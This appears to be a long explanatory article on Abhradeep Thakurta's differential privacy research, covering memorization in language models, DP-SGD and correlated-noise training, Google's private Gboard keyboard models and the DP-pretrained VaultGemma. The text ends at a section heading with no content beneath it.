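# Abhradeep Thakurta's privacy research and memorization in large models

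## What does differential privacy promise about memorized training data?

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical limit on how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Abhradeep Thakurta, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has spent most of a career applying that limit to machine learning, where the computation is training and the result is the trained model. This work is pressing because large language models can repeat passages from their training text, some of which is private and much of which is under copyright. In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) count more than one hundred pending lawsuits alleging that generative AI infringes copyright.

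Thakurta completed a doctorate at Pennsylvania State University in May 2013 under Adam Smith, who co-wrote the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, according to Smith's *Curriculum vitae* (2026). Thakurta then held a postdoctoral post at Stanford and Microsoft Research, followed by research jobs at Yahoo and Apple. A USENIX speaker biography, *Abhradeep Guha Thakurta, University of California, Santa Cruz*, names Thakurta as the primary algorithm designer for differential privacy on Apple's iOS 10. As a professor at Santa Cruz, Thakurta gave a short talk, *Data Privacy: From Theory to Practice*, on how differential privacy moved from theoretical computer science to large deployments in industry and government. Thakurta then joined Google Brain, and a March 2026 mathematics paper by Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, lists Thakurta's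 affiliation as Google DeepMind.

### Memorization, extraction and membership inference

Memorization is a model's retention of specific training text, shown when the model can reproduce that text or a near copy. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) add that the copy must cover a substantial portion of the original, and that memorization happens during training, whether or not anyone later looks for it. Extraction is the recovery of training data by querying or inspecting the trained model.

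Membership inference is a more limited attack, in which the attacker already has a record and tries to work out whether it was in the training data. The simplest attacks rely on the model's loss (its measure of error), which tends to be lower on training examples, as Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs*. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, an attacker who learns that a patient's file was included effectively learns the diagnosis.

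Reproducing a sentence does not prove memorization on its own, since a capable model can complete a stock phrase that was not in its training data. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares training passages with similar passages that the model cannot have seen. On Wikipedia entries, the open model OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen endings of 10 tokens (words or pieces of words) about 24% as often as endings from its training data, so counting every short match as memorization overstates it. Relying on extraction can also miss memorized passages, because some are too improbable to appear in practice through repeated sampling. For 50-token passages from books, the researchers found cases in which a probability of only 10⁻²⁷ was still higher than predictability could explain.

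People can sometimes extract very large amounts of training text from a model. In tests from August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3, without bypassing a safeguard in either case. They counted only long, near-verbatim stretches, so chance resemblance is not a plausible explanation. But they tried eleven books in copyright, and most of their experiments recovered 10% or less. A famous novel is also unusual training data, because quotations and copies of it are all over the web. A medical record or a private email may appear only once, and one might hope that a model would not memorize it.

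### Why a well-behaved model can still leak

*The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) showed that a small language model can memorize a secret before it starts to overfit. The researchers added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a model on the result. The model had about 600,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), too few to store the news by rote, and they stopped training before its performance on fresh text began to suffer. Given the sentence's opening words and the first few digits, the model completed the number. The usual remedies for overfitting did not prevent this kind of memorization. Only differentially private training eliminated it, though it made the model somewhat less useful.

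Papernot and Thakurta (2021), in *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?*, explain why one should expect such results. A model can generalize, or perform well on new examples, without preserving privacy, and they call the belief otherwise a common misconception. A medical model should learn that smokers are more likely to have heart disease without learning whether Jane Smith has it. Generalization describes average behavior over a whole population, which one patient barely affects, but privacy has to hold for everybody, including the patient whose record looks like no one else's. Differential privacy does imply generalization. A DP algorithm that does well on its training data will also do well on test data, because it cannot rely heavily on any single example.

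Cleaning the data first does not reliably protect it either. Papernot and Thakurta go through a series of methods for doing this, beginning with k-anonymity, which coarsens records until each one looks the same as at least k − 1 others. All of them turned out to be vulnerable to composition attacks, in which the attacker combines the released data with information from elsewhere. In the best-known case, researchers took film ratings that Netflix had released for a competition and matched them, by rating and date, with public ratings on the Internet Movie Database. They could then identify some of the Netflix customers and see ratings those people had never made public. The safety of these methods depends on what an attacker knows, which the people releasing the data cannot find out.

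A more recent attempt was InstaHide, which Huang, Song, Li and Arora proposed in 2020 for parties who want to train a model together without showing one another their images. Each party shares only encoded versions of its images, which are meant to hide the originals but still be useful for training. Thakurta and eight co-authors, with Nicholas Carlini as first author, showed within the year that the scheme was insecure. The dblp bibliography *Abhradeep Thakurta* lists their work first as *An Attack on InstaHide* and then, in its 2021 conference version, as *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* Papernot and Thakurta treat this failure as the same kind as the Netflix one. InstaHide relied on its encoding being hard to undo, and that kind of protection fails once someone finds a way to undo it.

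Differential privacy is a condition on the algorithm that holds for any attacker and any dataset, which is what Papernot and Thakurta conclude a privacy guarantee should be.

### The definition

Take two datasets, S and S′, that differ only in one record. Training with DP is random, so each dataset leads to a range of possible models, some more probable than others. In the form that *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise* (2026) gives, a training algorithm A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

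P[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · P[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Epsilon limits the ratio between the two probabilities, so a smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee. Leaving δ aside, an ε of 0.1 means that one person's record can make any outcome at most about 1.1 times as likely. At an ε of 2, the factor is about 7.4. Delta allows for rare failures and needs to be tiny, because an algorithm that published a randomly chosen person's entire record with probability δ, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the inequality.

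The inequality holds for any set of results E, including the set of models on which a particular attack succeeds. An attacker with a faster computer or better outside information corresponds to a different E, so the inequality still applies. Someone who trains with DP therefore doesn't have to guess what else is on the web, as Netflix would have had to.

The definition leaves open what counts as one "record." This unit, called the privacy unit, may be a sequence of text, a training example, or everything one user contributed. User-level protection is stronger and harder to achieve. It matters a good deal in federated learning, where phones keep the raw data and send model updates to a server, because one phone may hold thousands of messages.

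### How DP-SGD meets the definition

Neural networks normally learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small batch of examples and changes the parameters slightly in a direction that reduces the average error on them. DP-SGD alters this procedure so that no example can have much influence on any one update. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) describes it as the state-of-the-art method for private training.

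1. The algorithm draws a batch at random. In the standard analysis each of the N training examples enters with the same small probability q, independently of the rest.
2. It computes a separate gradient gᵢ for each example in the batch. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per parameter, that gives the direction and strength of the change this example calls for. Ordinary SGD needs only the average.
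3. It clips each gradient to a maximum length C by multiplying it by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
4. It sums the clipped gradients and adds random Gaussian noise to every coordinate, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
5. It divides the noisy sum by the expected batch size, qN, and moves the parameters by that amount times the learning rate η.

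Without clipping, one very unusual patient record could produce a gradient of any length, and no fixed amount of noise would be sure to hide it. After clipping, adding or removing that record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, and the noise is scaled to C. Patterns shared by many patients survive the noise much better, because those patients' gradients point in similar directions and add up while the noise stays the same size. Larger batches therefore usually improve the tradeoff between privacy and accuracy, which Papernot and Thakurta admit is counterintuitive.

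Drawing each batch at random also strengthens the guarantee, because a record left out of the batch cannot affect that step, and an observer does not know which steps used the record. If a step would have an ε of 1 when the record is certain to take part, a 1% chance of taking part lowers that step's ε to ln(1 + 0.01 × (e − 1)), or about 0.017. Papernot and Thakurta warn that many implementations of SGD instead shuffle the data and go through it in order, in which case this calculation does not apply.

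Privacy loss accumulates with each training step, and a large network takes many thousands of steps to train. To keep the same overall guarantee, the noise added at each step has to grow with the square root of the number of steps, so four times as many steps require twice as much noise.

Papernot and Thakurta credit the method to three papers. Song, Chaudhuri and Sarwate introduced SGD with differentially private updates in 2013. In 2014, Bassily, Smith and Thakurta gave efficient algorithms for private training and tight bounds on the error that privacy makes unavoidable. Their results were mainly for convex problems, which are mathematically simpler than neural networks. In 2016, Abadi and colleagues at Google applied the approach to deep learning, with a much tighter bound on the total privacy loss over many steps.

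The mechanism that hides Jane Smith's unusual details also hides patterns that only a handful of patients share. Papernot and Thakurta list this first among the obstacles to deployment, noting that a medical model trained with DP has a limited ability to learn about people with rare conditions. I don't expect better engineering to remove the problem entirely, because differential privacy by definition limits the influence of a few records.

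### What an attacker can gain

The definition turns directly into a limit on guessing. Suppose that one training record contains a secret, such as an account number, that appears nowhere else. A model trained without the record is no help in finding it, so an attacker guesses correctly with some probability p, the same as without any model. Now let E be the set of models from which the attacker would arrive at the right answer. The inequality says that with the real model, the probability of success is at most

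e^ε · p + δ.

If an attacker could guess a secret one time in a million and ε is 2, the first term of the bound is 7.389 × 0.000001, or about 7.4 in a million. The attacker could be about seven times more likely to succeed than by guessing alone, but would still almost certainly fail. A delta of 10⁻¹⁰ adds almost nothing to the bound, but a delta of 10⁻⁵ would add 10 in a million, more than the first term. The calculation also assumes that the secret appears in only one record, and the bound is weaker if the text is repeated in others.

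The same ε protects much less against membership inference, because the attacker starts with a much better chance of guessing correctly. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Jane Smith's record was in the training data. With a negligible δ, DP caps the attacker's chance of answering correctly at e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 88% for an ε of 2. Real attacks may do far worse, but the theorem does not rule out 88%. So a guarantee that all but rules out the extraction of a long random number may not prevent an attacker from inferring whether a person's record was in the data.

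For this reason, some of the language around DP is a little too strong. In the version of their post that the US standards agency NIST published, Papernot and Thakurta write that DP lets us "prevent memorization", but they also write, more precisely, that it can "quantify and bound" leakage. The strength of the bound depends on ε, and they acknowledge that useful models often need an ε so large that the theoretical guarantee is weak. They advise practitioners in that position to attack their own models and see what leaks, as an aid to interpreting the guarantee, not as a substitute for it.

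## How did the guarantee reach a language model in daily use?

In February 2022 Google announced that it had put a differentially private language model into Gboard, its phone keyboard, to suggest the next word to people typing in Spanish. McMahan and Thakurta (2022), in *Federated Learning with Formal Differential Privacy Guarantees*, wrote that to their knowledge this was the first production neural network trained directly on user data to be announced with a formal DP guarantee. People type addresses, passwords and private messages on their phones, so a keyboard model that memorizes this text could do harm. But according to McMahan, Xu and Zhang (2024), in *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice*, keyboard models still need the typed text to perform well, even when the developer has web data and much larger language models.

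### Data minimization and anonymization

Google was already training its keyboard models with federated learning. In each round, the server sends the current model to a few thousand phones. Each phone briefly trains the model on text typed on it and sends back the change in the parameters. The server then averages these changes to update the model.

McMahan and Thakurta describe this as data minimization. The server collects only what one training task needs, combines it early with updates from other phones, and then discards it. Anonymization is a separate requirement that the finished model not memorize anything unique to one person, such as a credit card number. Federated learning does not ensure this, because a model can memorize a number just as well from updates as from a central database. Sometimes an update barely hides the data it was computed from. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation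 for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) notes that in logistic regression, a simple statistical model, the gradient for one example is that example's data multiplied by a number.

DP can supply the anonymization, but the privacy unit has to be large enough. Suppose Jane Smith has typed her address in forty messages. A guarantee with an ε of 0.1 for each message allows an ε of 4 for all forty, which is much weaker. User-level DP treats everything she typed as one unit. Federated learning makes this fairly easy because each phone summarizes everything typed on it in a single update. Clipping that update limits the phone's influence, however many messages it holds. Strictly, Gboard's unit is the device, so someone who contributes from two phones gets a weaker guarantee.

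### Why random sampling fails on phones

Kairouz, McMahan and colleagues (2021) write in *Practical and Private (Deep) Learning Without Sampling or Shuffling* that randomly drawing k of n examples reduces the noise DP-SGD needs at a step to about k/n of what it would otherwise be. Gboard used 6,500 phones a round out of an estimated 4.2 million used to type in Spanish, so random sampling could in principle have cut the noise by a factor of about 650.

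But Google can't draw phones at random. A phone joins training only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi, and the number of such phones varies widely during the day. McMahan and Thakurta give the example of a round that needs 1,000 phones when exactly 1,000 are available. The server can take all of them, so that the selection isn't random and the privacy loss is large, or it can stop and wait for more.

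For this reason Google's previous method, DP-FedAvg, had no meaningful formal guarantee. It clipped the updates and added noise, and privacy audits ruled out some forms of memorization. In 2020 Thakurta and four colleagues proposed having phones check in at random times, but this would have required complex changes to Google's systems, and it too worked well only when many phones were available.

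### DP-FTRL and noise that cancels

Kairouz and colleagues, including Thakurta, gave up on sampling altogether. Their algorithm, DP-FTRL (short for "follow the regularized leader"), has a guarantee that holds whatever order the data arrive in. It relies on the fact that ordinary gradient descent accumulates gradients. After t steps, the model's parameters are

θₜ = θ₀ − η(g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ),

where θ₀ is the starting point, η is the learning rate and the g's are the gradients. The running sum therefore matters more than any single gradient. If every step adds fresh independent noise, the running sum after 1,000 steps contains 1,000 doses of it.

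Tree aggregation reduces this accumulation. The server sums the gradients in pairs, fours, and eights, and adds independent noise once to each gradient and each sum. It then builds every running sum from as few of these noisy values as possible. For four steps, let a be the noise on g₁, b the noise on g₁ + g₂, c the noise on g₃, and d the noise on the sum of all four gradients.

| Step | Noisy pieces in the running sum | Noise in the running sum | Noise added at this step | Variance with the tree | Variance with independent noise |
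|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | g₁ | a | a | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | (g₁ + g₂) | b | b − a | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | (g₁ + g₂), g₃ | b + c | c | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | (g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) | d | d − b − c | 3 | 4 |

At step 2 the server subtracts the noise a that it added at step 1, and at step 4 it subtracts b and c, leaving only d. The gradient g₁ contributes to three noisy pieces, so each piece needs three times the variance to give the same protection as adding noise once. In this small example, the tree therefore leaves more noise in the running sum than independent noise would until the last step. Over 2,048 steps, a gradient contributes to at most 12 pieces and a running sum needs at most 11, so the variance never exceeds 12 × 11 = 132. With independent noise and no privacy benefit from sampling, it reaches 2,048.

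In real training, each gradient depends on the model, which already depends on earlier noise. Smith and Thakurta had shown in 2013 that tree aggregation remains private in this situation. Repeated participation is harder to handle because one phone can affect the same piece of the tree several times. Kairouz and colleagues overlooked this in one of their original privacy calculations and published a correction. On standard benchmarks, DP-FTRL still did better than DP-SGD with ideal random sampling when ε was fairly large. At smaller values of ε, DP-FTRL needed somewhat more computation to match DP-SGD.

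### The Spanish model and its guarantee

The Spanish model was a recurrent neural network with about 1.3 million parameters. Google trained it for 2,000 rounds over six days. Each round used 6,500 phones, and no phone took part more than once in 24 hours. The model made better predictions than the DP-FedAvg model it replaced. McMahan and Thakurta give its guarantee as ρ = 0.81 in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of DP that suits Gaussian noise.

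To define zCDP, let L be the logarithm of how many times more probable a training result is with one user's data than without it. Training satisfies ρ-zCDP if, for every pair of datasets that differ in one user and every α > 1,

(1/(α − 1)) · ln E[e^((α−1)L)] ≤ ρα,

where E denotes the average over results of training with the user's data. In the typical case of Gaussian noise, L follows a normal distribution with mean ρ and variance 2ρ. For the Spanish model that means an average of 0.81 and a standard deviation of about 1.27. A smaller ρ is better, and the ρ's of successive steps simply add up.

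A standard formula converts ρ into the more familiar parameters:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 10⁻¹⁰, this gives ε = 0.81 + 2√(0.81 × 23.03) ≈ 9.447, so e^ε is about 12,700. By the guessing bound, an attacker looking for a random ten-digit number that appears on only one phone would succeed with a probability of at most about 1.3 in a million, which all but rules out extraction. For a six-digit code, which anyone can guess one time in a million, the bound rises to about 1.3%. The guarantee is useless against membership inference, since an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right could in theory be right more than 99.99% of the time.

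The conversion makes the guarantee look weaker than it is, because it reduces the whole distribution of L to one extreme value. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (Pillutla, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial monograph that Thakurta co-wrote, uses a more exact measure for Gaussian noise. It compares the attacker's task to telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by μ = √(2ρ), which is 1.27 here. This limits the chance of finding the six-digit code to about 1 in 4,000 and the membership attacker's accuracy to about 74%. The model therefore offers some protection against membership inference, but hardly enough for someone who needs to keep their participation secret.

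McMahan and Thakurta pointed out that the US Census Bureau chose a weaker guarantee, with a ρ of 2.63, for the 2020 census. But they also wrote that they were "still far" from being able to call the approach possible, "let alone practical", for most machine learning models or products. Gboard had an unusually favorable combination of a small model and millions of phones.

### Stronger guarantees for later keyboards

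By 2023 Google had trained more than twenty Gboard language models with DP and required it for future ones, as Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*. A new Spanish model lowered ρ from 0.81 to 0.35 while making slightly better predictions. ρ fell mainly because phones waited six days between contributions instead of one. Training the models on public web text first also helped, since they then needed fewer rounds on private data.

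The strength of the guarantee varied with the number of speakers. The next-word model for US English, with an estimated 15 million devices, had an ε of 4.49. The model for European Portuguese, with about 830,000 devices, had a weaker ε of 13.69. In a small population each phone has to take part in training more often, so people who type in less common languages tend to get weaker protection.

Better patterns of noise helped too. Pillutla and colleagues treat tree aggregation as one member of a large family, in which a matrix specifies how much of each earlier step's noise to cancel. A simple alternative is to subtract a fixed fraction λ of the previous step's noise:

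ĝₜ = gₜ + zₜ − λzₜ₋₁.

Here ĝₜ is the noisy gradient and the z's are independent noise. A larger λ cancels more of the previous noise, but the z's must be larger to keep the same guarantee. For n steps, λ = 1 − 1/√n is a good compromise. Over 10,000 steps, this cancels 99% of the previous noise and reduces the worst variance in the running sum to about a hundredth of what independent noise would give. More elaborate patterns do better. In a 40-step simulation with an optimized pattern, the average error in individual gradients rose from 1.10 to 1.70, but the error in the running sum fell from 6.02 to 2.34.

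On one production keyboard model, replacing the tree with a pattern that Thakurta and six colleagues had developed lowered ρ from 0.52 to 0.24 with all other settings unchanged. But the new pattern required engineers to estimate in advance how often phones would return, and the server to store hundreds of noise vectors, each as large as the model. McMahan and colleagues then found a pattern that needs only about four such vectors and performs nearly as well.

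How much correlated noise helps depends on the problem. *Correlated Noise Provably Beats Independent Noise for Differentially Private Learning* (Choquette-Choo, Pillutla and colleagues, 2023), which Thakurta also co-wrote, calculates the error that remains after very long training. When the task is to estimate an average, the error due to privacy is proportional to η/ρ with independent noise and to η² log²(1/η)/ρ with the best correlated noise, where η is the learning rate and a larger ρ means weaker privacy. The advantage is therefore greatest at low learning rates. In linear regression, independent noise causes an error that grows with the number of parameters. With correlated noise, the error depends mainly on the number of directions in which the data vary substantially, which may be far smaller. In the other directions, the gradients are too weak to correct the model after noise has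 moved it, so canceling the noise makes a large difference. These proofs cover only simpler problems than neural networks, for which the evidence is experimental.

### Checking what the server does

Until recently, all of these guarantees required users to trust Google's servers to add the noise. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) names this as one of the main unsolved problems. By then Google had launched more than thirty Gboard models with DP, but neither users nor outside auditors could confirm what the servers were doing. Phones' limited memory and processing power also restricted federated learning to models with millions of parameters.

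*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that addresses both problems. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to servers, which train the model inside trusted execution environments. These hardware-protected areas hide data from the server's operator and can prove which software is running. Before uploading, a phone checks that a public log lists the programs allowed to process its data. Only those programs can obtain the decryption keys, and outsiders can inspect their code to see whether it adds the right noise.

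Federated learning originally meant that raw data stayed on the phone. In 2024 Daly and colleagues at Google proposed a new definition based on users' control over their data, which allows the data to leave the phone. Data minimization now depends on the security of the hardware, and they acknowledge that current hardware has known weaknesses.

The change also improves the guarantee, because the server no longer has to wait for phones to connect and can space out each phone's contributions as evenly as possible. Over 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone took part more than three times, compared with up to eight in the old system. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, a model with a ρ of 0.215 did as well on typing speed and corrections as the existing model, whose ρ was 0.641. By the formula above, with the same δ, the smaller ρ lowers ε from about 8.3 to 4.7.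 Training took three weeks, down from two months.

The largest models Google has trained this way so far have 10 million parameters. Daly and colleagues write that much larger models may need graphics processors inside the protected hardware and faster communication between servers.

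## Can a large language model be trained privately, and what does it cost?

Large language models have billions of parameters, at least a hundred times as many as Google's largest federated keyboard models. In theory, this should make private training much harder. DP-SGD clips each example's gradient to the same maximum length C regardless of model size, but it adds noise to every parameter. Noise with standard deviation σC in each of p coordinates has a total length of about σC√p, which is about 31,600σC for a billion parameters.

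Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved that no algorithm can avoid this problem in general. They studied convex problems and scaled them so that the average error can exceed its minimum by at most 1. In the worst case, leaving out constants and logarithms, the best possible (ε, δ)-DP algorithm exceeds the minimum by

√p/(εn),

where n is the number of training examples. With δ = 0 the excess is larger, p/(εn). For a billion parameters and an ε of 1, keeping the excess down to 0.01 would take about 3 million examples, or 100 billion if δ is 0. The worst cases are simple ones, similar to publishing the averages of p unrelated yes-or-no facts about a group of people. Each parameter then has something separate to learn, and the noise interferes with all of them.

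### Why private fine-tuning works anyway

By 2022 researchers had fine-tuned models such as BERT and GPT-2 (trained them further, usually on a smaller dataset) with an ε between 2 and 6, and the models performed nearly as well as those fine-tuned without privacy. Larger models often did better than smaller ones, contrary to what worst-case analysis suggests. *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2022), which Thakurta co-wrote, proposes that fine-tuning depends on far fewer directions than the model has parameters.

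Take the gradient of the average loss and remove its components in the k most important directions. If the length of what remains is never more than 1/kᶜ, for some c above 1/2, the excess error in a convex problem is at most about

√(k ln(1/δ))/(εn) + 1/kᶜ.

The first term comes from noise in the k important directions and the second from everything else. Noise in the other directions moves the parameters but hardly affects the loss. The bound holds for every k, so one can choose the k that makes it smallest, and it does not depend on the total number of parameters. Suppose that c = 1 and εn/√ln(1/δ) = 1,000. With k = 100, the bound is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. If all 7 million directions of a model mattered equally, the first term would be about 2.6, more than the largest possible error.

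Li and colleagues tested the idea on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model, by fine-tuning about 7 million of its parameters to recognize whether a film review is positive. Accuracy was about 90% with an ε of 8 and 92% without privacy. They then collected 2,000 gradients, found the main directions among them and repeated the private training, keeping only the part of each gradient that lay along the top 100 directions. They still added noise to all 7 million coordinates, and the model did as well as before. The experiment covered one small model and an easy task, and the proofs do not cover neural networks, because training them is not a convex problem. The researchers call their account a "possible explanation".

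### What public pretraining adds

These models had all been pretrained on public text without DP before the private training began. Public pretraining helps private models far more than ordinary ones. *Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023), which Thakurta also co-authored, cites results from a task in which a model describes table entries in words. The descriptions are scored with BLEU, which compares them with human-written ones. Starting from a pretrained GPT-2 raised the score from 65.73 to 69.46 without privacy, and from 24.25 to 63.19 with an ε of 8.

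Their explanation is that training has two phases. One can picture the loss of a neural network as a landscape with many basins, some deeper than others. Training first has to reach a good basin and then find its lowest point. Early on, the gradient toward the right basin may be weak, so privacy noise can easily send the model into a worse one. Public data can guide the choice of basin without noise, even if it is too scarce or too unlike the private data to find the lowest point.

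To prove that this can happen, Ganesh and colleagues constructed a problem in which each phase requires estimating an average. With n private examples in d dimensions, the squared error is about d/(ε²n²) + 1/n, compared with about 1/n without privacy. The table shows a small case with ε = 1 and constants left out, where the second phase's error is multiplied by ten.

| Data | Choosing a basin (10,000 dimensions) | Finding its lowest point (10 dimensions) |
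|---|---|---|
| 10 public examples, no noise | 1/10 = 0.1 | 10 × 1/10 = 1 |
| 100 private examples, with DP | 10,000/100² + 1/100 ≈ 1 | 10 × (10/100² + 1/100) = 0.11 |

Training on either dataset alone fails at one of the phases, but using the public data first and the private data second gives a total error of about 0.2. A version of the theorem also covers any amount of public data from a different distribution. "Necessary" in the paper's title is a little strong, because with 100,000 private examples instead of 100, private training would succeed without public data. The researchers say their result is better read as showing that a little public data can replace a great deal of private data.

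Their experiments fit the theory. In one, they treated 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, as public and the other 58,000 as private. They allowed 200 passes over the public images, before or after the private training, and accuracy was highest when all 200 came first. In another, reducing the noise in the first private pass gave 54.0% accuracy at an ε of 8, compared with 52.0% for reducing it in the last pass. At an ε of 1, the difference was only 0.4 percentage points. They also found that a speech model with public pretraining ended up in the same basin as one trained without privacy, while a fully private model did not. This comparison is less convincing because the fully private model took 20 times as many noisy steps.

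### Is web data really public?

When a model is pretrained on public data, DP protects only the fine-tuning data. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* to calling such models private. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' messages with an ε of 0.1. A man named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his own phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully say that its guarantee still holds, because the number came from the pretraining data. GPT-2 did memorize the phone number of a real Peter W., who had included it with technical documents in a report to the government. Its training data also contained a transcript of a long online conversation whose participants probably did not know that anyone had recorded it.

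Tramèr and colleagues argue that a model can harm people's privacy even when someone else put the information online, because the model can spread it much more widely. They compare this to gathering a stranger's scattered personal details and posting them in one place, which does harm even if each detail was already accessible. They also worry that people who see a "private" model reveal their data will stop trusting DP where it covers all the data, as in the US census.

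Their other main criticism is of the evidence that public pretraining works. Every category in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, a larger image collection that researchers often use for pretraining. OpenAI's CLIP model classifies 96.2% of CIFAR-10 correctly without training on any of it. Good results on such a test are weak evidence that pretraining would help with medical records or other sensitive data that may be rare on the web. A later study came close to non-private accuracy on chest X-rays, but it did not include a model trained privately from scratch for comparison, so it is hard to tell how much the pretraining contributed.

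Ganesh, Thakurta and colleagues write that they "concur with all the concerns" in this critique. I think the first concern rules out calling the whole model private, though a hospital that only needs to protect its own records can still reasonably use public pretraining.

### Do models forget their pretraining data?

If later training erased the details of earlier examples, pretraining data would have some protection even without DP. In 2018, Feldman, Mironov, Talwar and Thakurta showed that in convex problems, noisy training protects examples used early better than those used late. In *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples* (2022), Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues, including Thakurta, Tramèr and Carlini, looked for a similar effect in ordinary training.

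The researchers trained pairs of models on the same data, but gave one model in each pair a few extra examples. As they continued training without those examples, they checked how well an attacker could still detect or extract them. In some experiments, the extra examples appeared at a single step in the middle of training. In others, they were present from the start and later removed, which resembles pretraining followed by fine-tuning.

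For extraction, the researchers planted a random secret and ranked all possible secrets by the model's loss. They measured success by the secret's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true one).

Each point of exposure lost doubles the number of guesses an attacker needs. In a speech recognition model, exposure fell from 14.0 to 5.6 within 10,000 steps of removing the secrets from the training data, making them about 330 times harder to guess. After another 40,000 steps it was about 2, slightly above the level for secrets the model had never seen. A language model with 110 million parameters forgot planted strings of random tokens within 10,000 steps. An image model forgot more slowly. It saw the extra examples ten times, and after ten more passes through the data without them, membership inference still had a precision of about 65%, compared with 50%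 for guessing.

Models took longer to forget examples that they had seen many times or that were unusually hard to learn. Forgetting is also not guaranteed. The researchers showed this with k-means, a method that sorts data into a fixed number of clusters, by constructing a case in which one outlier determined how the clusters formed. Adding more data did not undo its effect, and membership inference was 97% accurate. Neural networks also did not forget when the attacker knew all the other data and the exact order of training, because such an attacker can rerun the training with and without the example and see which result matches. Real attackers rarely know this much, so in practice the random order of the data helps to hide early examples.

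This only partly answers Tramèr and colleagues. GPT-2 still had Peter W.'s phone number memorized when its training ended, and a model has little time to forget text from late in pretraining. Jagielski and colleagues say their attacks cannot prove that a model has forgotten something, and that measuring forgetting should not replace guarantees such as DP.

### VaultGemma

The alternative is to use DP from the first step of pretraining. According to *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (2025), the largest models trained with DP at the beginning of 2025 had hundreds of millions of parameters, partly because private training relies on very large batches. In September, Google released VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained entirely with DP-SGD. In Google's announcement, *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that for a given amount of computing,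 private training calls for a much smaller model and much larger batches than non-private training.

*VaultGemma* (2025) reports an average batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of about 0.614. Google used this large batch to reduce the effect of adding noise to a billion parameters. The noise has a total length of about 0.614 × 31,600 = 19,400 times the clipping length C, but dividing by the batch size reduces this to about 0.04 times C. With a batch of 500, it would be 39 times C, and the noise would overwhelm any gradient. Google trained the model on 2,048 of its own TPU chips for 100,000 steps, which covered about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes through a dataset of 13 trillion.

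The guarantee is an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guessing bound, a factor of about 7.4 at this ε, therefore covers a secret that appears in only one sequence. However, the privacy unit is a sequence rather than a person, and repeated copies count as separate units.

Google also tested for memorization directly by giving the model the first 50 tokens of roughly 1 million training samples and checking whether it produced the next 50, exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. It found no cases, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had some. Zero cases in a million random samples is still statistically compatible with a rate of up to about three in a million.

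VaultGemma's named contributors include Christopher Choquette-Choo and Daogao Liu, both frequent or recent co-authors of Thakurta's, but not Thakurta. For its definition of neighboring datasets, the technical report cites the DP-FTRL paper that Thakurta co-wrote. Under this definition, two datasets are neighbors if replacing a record with a blank, instead of removing it, turns one into the other.

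The model is much less capable than a comparable one trained without privacy, as these benchmark scores show:

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| SIQA (everyday social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |

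Google puts VaultGemma about five years behind non-private models. Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of the data and much of the design of Gemma 2, an older generation than Gemma 3. But the gap is clearly largest on TriviaQA, which tests whether a model has retained particular facts.

No language model larger than VaultGemma seems to have been pretrained wholly with DP since. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) calls VaultGemma the first billion-parameter language model trained this way, but itself uses DP to fine-tune an existing model that suggests code. In a June 2026 talk on the software behind VaultGemma, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) also focused on companies that want to protect their fine-tuning data.

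### Privacy and false statements

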